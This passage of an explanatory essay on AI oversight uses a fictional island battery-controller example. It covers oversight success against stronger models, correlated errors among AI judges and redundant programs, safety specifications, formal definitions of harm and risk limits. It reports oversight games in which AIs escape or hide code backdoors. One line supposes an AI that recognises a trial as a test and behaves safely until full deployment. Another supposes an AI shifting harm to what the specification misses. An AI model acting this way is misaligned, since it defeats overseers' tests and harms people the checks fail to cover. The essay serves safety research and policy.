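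Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a capability gap more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated the models' general ability in Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first trusted overseer.

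| Game | What the overseer has to do | Oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap widens. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply, as in (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If each of five steps succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

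These figures may not carry over to real oversight. The overseers were AI models, not people, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In the code game, stronger models succeeded more often because more of the faults they wrote worked, not because they were better at hiding working faults. Debate gave the most encouraging result, since more capable judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

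*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found a similar decline without any training against the overseer. An AI system that checked medical answers for errors generally detected fewer of them when a stronger model had written the answer. Answer length explained roughly 35% to 43% of the difference between models. The system missed more errors in longer answers, and the median answer from OpenAI's o3 had 492 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 204 for a weaker model called OpenBio.

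There is no common scale for comparing these results with a world model's errors. Engels and colleagues measure how often an overseer wins a game, Kenton and colleagues measure how accurate a judge's verdicts are, and Wang measures the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. We can't convert any of these into *e*, the chance that a world model is wrong at a given step. A fair test would have the same planner search equally hard for a way past each safeguard, and would count the harmful plans that went ahead.

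Even similar figures may not be comparable. Suppose the island's AI proposes a harmful plan one day in ten, and engineers who read every plan miss a quarter of the harmful ones. A harmful plan then goes ahead on 2.5% of days, close to the 2.4% for possible model error. But the 2.5% is an estimate of how often harmful plans go ahead, while the 2.4% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. That bound holds only if *e* is still 1 in 1,000 in the states the planner chooses to reach.

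## One shared specification error compared with many separate rating errors

Two safeguards can let through the same number of harmful plans on average but carry very different risks. Suppose 100 islands adopt the same battery controller. Over 100 days, the AI submits one plan per island per day, or 10,000 in total. Of these, 100 plans, one on each island, would let the voltage sag and ruin the local clinic's vaccines.

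With output evaluation, a different rater reads each plan and has a 1% chance of missing a harmful one, independently of the other raters. With guaranteed-safe AI, a verifier checks every plan against one specification that all the islands share. This specification has a 1% chance of leaving out voltage, in which case all 100 harmful plans pass. Otherwise, none do.

| | Separate raters | Shared specification |
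| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful plans that go ahead, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one goes ahead | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that more than ten go ahead | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 go ahead | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Whether one specification error is worse than many separate rating errors depends on how the harm adds up. If a single harmful plan were a catastrophe, the specification would be much safer, with a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of 63%. If each clinic could buy new vaccines, the two would cost the same on average. The specification is worse when 100 failures together do far more than 100 times the damage of one. A clinic that loses its vaccines can borrow from the next island, but if all 100 clinics lose theirs in the same winter, none has any to lend. Some patients may then die of diseases that the vaccines would have prevented, and correcting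 the error later can't undo those deaths.

Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which several safeguards or decisions fail together because they share one cause. An AI that searches for cheap plans may find the same gap on every island, so the 100 harmful plans needn't be a coincidence.

But a shared error is easier to repair. If a nurse on one island notices the problem, the engineers can add a voltage limit that every later plan on every island must meet. Correcting one rater doesn't correct the others. Suppose the harmful plans arrive one a day, and the nurse and the engineers take three days to find and fix the error. A faulty specification then lets through about three harmful plans instead of 100, and the average number let through falls from 1 to 0.03, while the raters' average stays at 1. But if all 100 plans arrive during one storm, or nobody learns that the vaccines are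 useless until an outbreak months later, the repair comes too late.

### One assumption in every aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how one mistaken safety assumption can affect a whole fleet. Its flight-control software could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if this happened by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. The crews faced several alarms at once and couldn't regain control, and 346 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not adequately considering how multiple alarms would affect pilots' responses.

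The assumption was part of the design, so every aircraft of the type had the same weakness, however carefully each had been built and inspected. Regulators grounded the whole fleet. The same repair also applied to every aircraft, in the form of revised software that compares two sensors before it acts. Similarly, if a world model wrongly assumed that the island's operators would respond to an alarm within a minute, the error would affect every plan that depended on that assumption.

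### Raters who make the same mistakes

The comparison so far has treated raters as independent, which they rarely are. For *k* raters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent raters is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The denominator is the factor by which correlation between the raters' errors increases the variance of their average error. Nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are as informative as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent raters. Adding more raters helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, about 3.3 here.

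All the harmful plans on the islands have the same flaw, so raters prone to overlooking voltage will tend to miss them together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the 100 raters who see a harmful plan are equivalent to about 3.3 independent raters. They still miss one plan on average, but the standard deviation rises from about 1 to 5.5, compared with about 10 for the shared specification. Correlated raters therefore carry some of the same risk of missing many plans at once.

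AI judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

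Using more capable judges doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that this effective number summarises how much independent information a panel provides and doesn't predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

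There is less evidence about people. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. People therefore seem more independent than AI judges. But the estimate treats the human raters as interchangeable, and it takes the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If most of them make the same mistake, it counts as correct, so the method can't detect the shared errors that matter most.

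Kaufman and Murali's experiment with programmers shows a shared cause of error. Participants caught 49% of the incorrect postconditions overall, but only 10% spotted the faulty postcondition for finding the common elements of two lists. If nine reviewers each had an independent 49% chance of catching an error, all nine would miss it about 0.2% of the time. With a 10% chance each, that rises to 39%. A persuasive AI could also become a shared cause of error by giving every rater the same misleading explanation.

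### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared errors through *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write programs for the same specification and the system chooses each output by vote. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

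Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

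Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities. In one case, programmers who had never talked to each other made the same mistake when determining whether three points lie on a straight line. They checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

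The result was controversial, partly because the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points to theory that supports the finding by predicting that programs will tend to fail together whenever some inputs are harder for everyone. He also suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. Its logic hides many internal errors except on certain inputs, so even unrelated errors tend to show up at the same time.

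AI coding agents make similar mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through the corners can be far larger.

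Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. The programs in each of the three languages also had exactly 419 shared failures, so the same mistake probably accounts for both figures. Voting removed most of the separate errors, but it couldn't remove an error that two of a group's three programs shared.

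The same pattern appears across a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs gave only 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and 24% if all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. That is a bad sign for safety specifications, because the cases they miss are often extreme.

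### Separately written specifications

All the programmers in these experiments worked from one specification. Knight and Leveson had corrected theirs after an earlier trial and didn't think it caused the common faults. In other experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was the main cause of common faults. One project to build nuclear reactor shutdown software began with 104 known faults, 12 of them in the specification. After testing, 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. If the island's specification leaves out voltage, 27 separately written controllers can all meet it and still ruin the vaccines.

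Several teams could each write their own specification. Knight and Leveson mention one experiment with three specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three. Different authors would be better, though they can still leave out the same requirement. If none of the islands' engineers know that the refrigerators need a steady voltage, three of them will probably each write a specification without a voltage limit.

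Specifications written by different AI systems may share errors. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), three models wrote specifications for programs that contained errors, and only about a quarter of each model's specifications were correct. If the models failed independently, all three would be wrong in about 42% of cases. If they always failed on the same cases, all three would be wrong in about 75%, and the second and third specifications would add nothing.

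The formal language can also cause the same error in several specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude examined 161 reference specifications in Lean and reported faults in 80 of them. It attributed at least part of the problem in 48 of the 80 to hazards of the Lean language. These are an AI's findings and some may be wrong, but such hazards are real. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Suppose three teams use natural numbers for power in kilowatts and require that supply minus demand never fall below zero. All three requirements would be true even during a total blackout, because Lean would evaluate the difference as 0.

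If the engineers compare world models from several AI systems, choosing systems from different companies may not make the errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies had almost the same error correlation (0.42) as three models from one company (0.40). Choosing programs from different models did help in Nogueira and colleagues' study, so the engineers would have to measure how much the errors overlap instead of inferring it from who developed the models.

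### Requiring a plan to meet several specifications

Redundancy can still help despite shared errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². The same reasoning applies to specifications. Suppose each specification has a 1% chance of omitting voltage and wrongly blocks 5% of good plans, and all these errors are independent.

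| Rule | Chance that the harmful plans pass | Good plans blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One specification | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| A plan must meet both of two | 1 in 10,000 | 9.8% |
| A plan must meet all of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.3% |
| A plan must meet any two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

Correlation reduces the benefit much more than the price. If two specifications each have a gap with probability *p*, and the correlation between them is *r*, both have it with probability

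*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.3, this is about 1 in 326 instead of 1 in 10,000, so the islands would get about a thirtieth of the expected protection. If the wrongful blocks are correlated to the same degree, the two specifications still block 8.3% of good plans, only slightly fewer than before.

They also couldn't easily find out what *r* is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software with extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Physical equipment has the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

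Blocking a plan does little harm if there is a safe alternative. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, which delayed trains but kept them safe. The islands likewise have a backup controller, although every wrongly blocked plan may mean a day of burning more diesel. Bishop compares stopping on disagreement with majority voting. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, a pair that stops on disagreement is safe 99% of the time, while a majority vote of three can mask any faults 97% of the time. But 18% of such pairs contain exactly one faulty program, and they will stop whenever its fault makes the two programs disagree.

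Several specifications can also contradict each other. One team might require the AI to cut power to exposed lines during storms to prevent fires, while another forbids cutting off any village. No plan for a stormy day could then meet both requirements. Bishop considers the value of separate specifications uncertain, partly because they may not be equivalent. When a plan must meet every team's safety requirements, some differences are useful because each team may include a danger that the others forgot, but the engineers have to find the conflicts before a storm occurs.

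Another option is to draft several specifications and keep one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system called Monty that does this, using a language model to write the candidates. On the main dataset, Monty succeeded 89.7% of the time with one model and 75.7% with another. Because only one specification is kept, this method doesn't add to the number of blocked plans, but it can't help if every candidate leaves out voltage.

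### Distributions over specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows a distribution over specifications, with weights set by people or a learning process. The verifier limits the weighted average risk, as it does with weighted theories about the world. If a specification that includes voltage has a weight of even 1%, a plan certain to ruin the vaccines has an average risk of at least 0.01, a hundred times the permitted 0.0001.

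This protection also blocks acceptable plans, because an overly strict specification needs only a small weight to reject them. If somebody gives a weight of 0.1% to the view that any flicker of a light bulb counts as harm, almost no plan will pass. The engineers could raise the limit or remove the strange specification, but then they would again be deciding which dangers to ignore.

Using a distribution over world models has a similar drawback. A small weight on a model in which two turbines often fail together would make the AI keep more power in reserve. If the turbines actually fail separately, this extra reserve would rule out some cheap, safe plans for the islands.

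### Teams with different knowledge

Separate teams help most if they find different things difficult. The students at two universities worked separately, but they were solving the same problem and made the same mistakes in geometry. Bishop describes later theoretical work showing that if developers differ enough in what they find hard, their programs can fail together even less often than if they failed independently. He found examples in a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland. For some pairs of faults, one program could only err by producing a 1 and the other only by producing a 0, so they could never both be wrong about the same value.

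The islands' grid engineers could write one specification, and the clinic staff could write another stating what they need from the electricity. The nurses know what a vaccine refrigerator needs, even if they know nothing about batteries. But they may require a steadier voltage than the grid can always provide, which would block harmless plans. The engineers could count how many plans it would block by checking last year's plans against the new requirement.

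A panel with more varied knowledge can be less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A less expert team is more useful if it can veto a plan than if it can outvote the experts, but each mistaken veto blocks a good plan.

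### Starting on a few islands

The islands could also try the specification in a few places before they all adopt it. Suppose ten islands use it for 20 days while the other 90 keep their backup controllers. If the specification omits voltage and each island gets a harmful plan once in 100 days on average, the trial will probably produce about two such plans, with an 86% chance of at least one. If a nurse notices one, the other 90 islands can avoid the same mistake.

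Because of the trial, the other islands don't use 1,800 daily plans. If the specification has no gap of this kind, which is 99% likely, voltage was no reason to withhold any of them. People also learn nothing from the trial about harm that appears only later, such as an outbreak the following winter, or only under conditions that didn't occur in those 20 days. An AI that recognised the trial as a test could avoid the gap until all 100 islands had joined.

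Finally, different islands could use different specifications. If two teams each write one for 50 islands, and each has an independent 1% chance of omitting voltage, the average number of harmful plans is still 1. The chance that all 100 go ahead falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while the chance that 50 go ahead is about 2%. Some failure is therefore more likely, but every clinic is less likely to lose its vaccines at once. Writing and auditing the specifications takes twice the work, and a repair may have to be made twice. No extra plans are blocked, because each plan still has to meet only one specification.

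## Who decides what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable

The people who write the specification decide that ruined vaccines at the clinics are a harm and that one blackout in about 27 years, a limit of 1 in 10,000, is acceptable. The verifier checks neither judgment. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe system, the specification encodes "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation, but the definition does not set out a procedure for this.

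Suppose a storm brings down a power line on the island, and the AI cuts off 500 homes for two hours, which prevents the whole island from losing power for a day. Engineers who want a specification to forbid harm need a mathematical definition of harm that settles whether the AI harmed those 500 households.

### Harm compared with what?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than a default and also worse than an outcome linked to some alternative event. The default is how well off the person could normally expect to be. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, summarise this definition in an appendix.

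Let *u*(*o*) be the person's utility in outcome *o*, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let *d* be the default utility. The event *X* = *x* harms the person if there are an alternative *x*′ and an outcome *o*′ such that

- H1: *u*(*o*) < *d*, where *o* is the actual outcome.
- H2: *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ causes *o* rather than *o*′, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

*Strict harm* also requires

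- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is what would really have happened under *x*′.

The outcomes *o*′ and *o*″ can differ because the test for causation in H2 lets us hold some facts fixed while we change *X*. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Under a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack.

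On the island, we assign a household a utility of 1 for normal service, 0.6 for a two-hour cut and 0 for a day-long blackout. Households expect normal service, so *d* is 1 and the cut meets H1. For H2, we remove the cut but hold fixed the fact that the island had no general blackout. The household then has normal service, so the cut harmed it. But if the AI had really done nothing, the household would have been without power for a day, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict.

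Beckers and colleagues analyse a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car and injuring him more severely. If the model contains only those two options, the car harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the stationary car. If the model includes this third option, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle whether Bob would have avoided the collision, but it identifies that as the point on which the two sides disagree.

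The islanders could have a similar argument about whether the diesel generator would have made the cut unnecessary.

| Baseline | What the household would have had | Verdict on the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | A day-long blackout (0) | No harm |
| Normal service | Uninterrupted power (1), even if no action could have provided it | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Best available action, if the generator could have carried the load | Uninterrupted power (1) | Strict harm |
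| Best available action, if only this cut could prevent the blackout | The same two-hour cut (0.6) | No harm |

Even if the physical events are identical in every row, whoever chooses the baseline and lists the actions the AI could have taken decides whether the plan passes.

Custom and contracts can also change the default. Beckers and colleagues note that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he normally expects one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. If the 500 households had accepted a discount in return for occasional two-hour cuts, their default might be 0.6, and the cut would do no harm. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength and give no general method for choosing the default.

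A different default can reverse a decision. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a patient can stay on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that cures completely but kills with a small probability *p*. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery looks better. If the patient has become used to life on medication, the default may be 0.5. Medication then causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so medication looks better.

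### The trouble with doing nothing

Ammann's 2026 programme plan suggests that a safety specification could limit the probability of a harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the AI hadn't acted. This baseline is appealing because it doesn't count a blackout that would have happened anyway against the AI, and because the verifier can run the world model with and without the AI's action and compare the results.

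*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) also measures harm against a default action. In one of its medical examples, the default is no treatment, and half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered on their own.

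*Quantifying Harm* objects that on this baseline a doctor who treats nobody also harms nobody, although 50% of the patients die instead of 20%. The paper uses being cured as the default and compares each treatment with all the alternatives. By this measure, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but whom treatment 2 would have saved, and treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues have their own objection, which is that an action can cause someone to fall below a default utility without being something we would want to call harm.

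The objection to a do-nothing baseline matters on the island because an AI could leave the batteries idle throughout a storm and still pass, however long the blackout lasted. Someone also has to define doing nothing, which could mean leaving the batteries idle, using the backup controller or handing the grid back to the human operators who used to run it. The baseline can deteriorate too. If the operators retire and the islanders scrap the backup controller, doing nothing will eventually mean a certain blackout, and almost any plan will look harmless by comparison. The engineers could prevent this by keeping the baseline at the level of service the island had before the AI arrived.

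Normal service has the opposite fault, because in a bad enough storm nobody can provide it and every plan harms someone. Forbidding only strict harm doesn't solve this. Suppose the AI can save the grid only by cutting off either the north or the south. Whichever it chooses, it strictly harms the households there, because they would have kept their power if it had chosen the other region. Doing nothing strictly harms everyone. Every plan is therefore forbidden, so the specification has to compare harms to different people.

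Deciding whether an event caused harm is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant causal models to have few variables, but a world model with thousands of rules may have many. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but admit that using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### How regulators chose their numbers

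People who agree on what counts as harm must still decide how often they will accept it. ARIA originally said it was aiming for guarantees for AI like those people have come to expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Regulators in those industries set their risk limits in different ways.

| Regulator | Limit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US and European aviation authorities | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could be catastrophic | The past accident rate of airliners |
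| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1986) | For people living near a plant, a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of their risk from other accidents | Comparison with ordinary accidents |
| UK Health and Safety Executive (2001) | A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 or more | Risks that society had already tolerated |

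Regulators calculated the aviation figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100, which allowed each condition to occur once per billion hours. European guidance describes the 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

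The nuclear goal could be set without a record of reactor accidents because it was 0.1% of the risk of death from ordinary accidents. Those killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the goal was about 1 in 2 million. The British limit for large accidents drew on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and of the risks that society had been prepared to tolerate there. But past tolerance is weak evidence of consent, because people may put up with a risk they cannot refuse.

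A single limit can't cover small and large accidents alike. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could require a *societal risk curve*, which sets the highest acceptable yearly frequency for events of each size. A common form is

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C*/*N*ᵃ,

where *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of events that affect at least *N* people, and *C* and *a* are numbers that somebody has to choose. If *a* is 1, an event ten times as large must be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which expresses a special aversion to disasters. Suppose a region accepts one power cut a year that affects 100 or more homes. It would then accept one that affects 10,000 or more every 100 years with *a* at 1, but only every 10,000 years with *a* at 2.

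The acceptable limit also depends on how many islands it covers. If 100 islands each run the maximum allowed blackout risk of 1 in 10,000 a day, there will be a blackout on one of them every 100 days on average. A regulator for all the islands may want a lower limit than any one island would choose for itself.

Operating records helped the older industries choose their limits and check that designs met them. The island has records of past blackouts, so its engineers could at least require the AI to do no worse. Nobody has comparable records for an AI that runs many grids at once or designs new medicines. People could still set a limit by comparing it with everyday risks, as the nuclear regulator did, but they would have no accident history to test whether the AI stays below it. A proof could supply a figure for the risk, but that figure would depend on the world model being right.

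Rules for advanced AI have so far defined the size of a harm in more detail than its probability. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law of September 2025 on frontier AI covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier would need a number for "material", which one company might read as 1 in 100 a year and another as 1 in a million. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. In Ammann's 2026 plan, acceptable risk levels likewise still need to be set through a legitimate procedure.

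### Who bears the risk

The simplest way to combine harms to different people is to add them up. Suppose the island has 2,500 homes, and five times a year the AI has to cut off 500 of them for two hours, which counts as a harm of 0.4 to each household affected. The yearly total is 5 × 500 × 0.4 = 1,000, whether the AI rotates the cuts or always chooses the same village. With rotation, every household has one cut a year. If the AI always chooses the same village, 500 households have five cuts each and the rest have none.

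*Quantifying Harm* deals with this by adding a penalty α to the total if the average harm to some group exceeds the average harm to everyone by more than β. In the island example, the village's average is 2 and the island's is 0.4, a difference of 1.6. If β is 1, the penalty applies to the plan that always cuts off the same village but not to the rotation. If α is large enough, the AI will choose a plan that harms no protected group disproportionately whenever there is one. If every plan harms some group disproportionately, the AI goes back to comparing totals.

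Someone has to choose the protected groups in advance, along with α and β. If the list includes villages but not people who depend on medical equipment at home, the AI could put most of the power cuts on those people without penalty. It might well do so by accident if their streets are the cheapest to disconnect.

People also don't judge risks by probability alone. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, driving at the speed limit carries a 1 in a million risk of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Even after hearing these figures, most people prefer a driverless car that drives at the limit. The paper reproduces this preference with a function *w* that replaces each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*), here treating a 1 in 2 million chance as zero. In other cases people give small probabilities too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many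 Americans drove instead of flying, which led to a net increase in deaths.

A specification that uses such weights may match how people feel about a risk but let more of them die. Using the actual probabilities instead may impose a trade-off that they would reject. Engineers cannot determine which to use from the proof or the statistics.

### Deliberation, votes and bargains

ARIA has asked researchers for tools that help people deliberate over specifications and acceptable risk, and for bargaining methods for when people can't reconcile their differences. Among the teams ARIA lists as funded, Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation, and Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick works on *social choice*, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences.

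Deliberation is the best of the three methods for finding out what belongs in the specification. A nurse can explain what a power cut does to a patient on a home ventilator, and people who had thought only about the price of electricity may change their minds. The islanders might also agree on a default, such as that nobody should go without power for more than two hours. But they may still disagree, and a small panel may not represent the people who aren't on it. Since AI can be very persuasive, the panel should know who wrote its briefing papers.

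Voting works well for choosing one number. Suppose five islanders want blackouts limited to one every 5, 10, 27, 50 and 100 years respectively, and each prefers limits closer to their own. The middle choice, 27 years, beats any of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. But voting ignores how much each person cares. If the islander who wants 100 years depends on a ventilator, her vote counts the same as that of someone who would mildly prefer a lower bill.

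Votes on who should bear the cuts can go round in a circle. Suppose three villages of equal size rank the options as follows.

| Village | Would rather cut off | Then | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | South | East | North |
| South | East | North | South |
| East | North | South | East |

Two of the three villages would rather cut off South than East, two would rather cut off East than North, and two would rather cut off North than South. The result then depends on the order of the votes, and therefore on who sets the agenda. Two villages could also agree to always cut off the third.

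Bargaining takes account of how much each side stands to gain. The standard solution, due to John Nash, chooses the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two sides get from the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without one. Suppose two villages have to share 10 hours of cuts a year, and without an agreement each would lose power for 12 hours. They split the cuts equally, 5 hours each. Now suppose the southern village buys a generator and would lose only 6 hours without an agreement. The solution gives 8 hours to the north and 2 to the south. The village that can best look after itself gets better terms because it needs the deal less, and the outcome again depends on a baseline.

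*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which Brill's project supported, treats collective consent as a problem in social choice. On the island, the problem is how many households must agree before the AI may expose all of them to a risk. A unanimity rule would let any one household keep everyone on the old controller, while a bare majority rule would let 1,251 households impose the risk on the other 1,249.

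*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems. It treats the people affected as voters and the AI's possible outcomes as candidates, so an AI that took their stated preferences into account would work like a voting rule. Many current systems ignore such input or have no way to receive it, which the paper calls arguably more extreme than a dictatorship, where at least one voter's preferences count. An AI that acts partly at random will also produce many different outcomes, so varied outputs don't prove that a system responds to people's preferences.

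By this standard, a specification that the engineers wrote alone is no more democratic than a set of ratings, but it gives the islanders something definite to vote on.

### Explicit numbers and borrowed authority

People who evaluate outputs make the same value judgments, but less visibly. One rater may compare a power cut with a day-long blackout and approve it, while another compares it with normal service and objects. A model trained on their ratings will blend the two baselines, and a household that has lost its power can't find out which baseline counted against it. If the baseline and limit are written down, the household can at least see what to challenge.

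But people can also trust a formal number more than they should. If the islanders hear that the AI is "proved safe to 1 in 10,000", many will assume that the proof produced the figure, when a few engineers may have chosen it after little discussion. The aviation limit of one in a billion looks precise, but it depends on an arbitrary figure of 100. The regulators published their reasoning, so anyone can see that assumption and dispute it.

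Harms that are hard to formalise are a more serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people sometimes dispute whether anyone has been harmed. Engineers will tend to specify what the meters record, such as hours without power, and are less likely to include the fear of someone on a ventilator who doesn't know when the next cut will come. Leaving such a harm out can make it worse, because an AI looking for a cheaper plan will shift harm to wherever the specification doesn't count it. A human rater might notice the ventilator patient, although a rater who sees only voltages and prices probably wouldn't.

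In Ammann's plan, the researchers succeed if specifications are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection" and accountable institutions act on them. Publication alone can't achieve that. The households that the AI cuts off would also need a way to appeal, and someone would need the power to change the baseline, the list of protected groups or the limit when an appeal succeeds.

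The verifier could help find the cases worth debating. Once the engineers have written several baselines, it can check the same plan against each one. If every baseline gives the same result, the choice of baseline needs no further debate for that plan. The cut to 500 homes passes when compared with doing nothing but fails when compared with normal service, so a residents' panel could decide before the storm season whether to allow it.

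## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme divides the work between people and AI

Since the £59 million British research programme Safeguarded AI began, its directors have changed their minds about which of these jobs people should do and which they can leave to AI.

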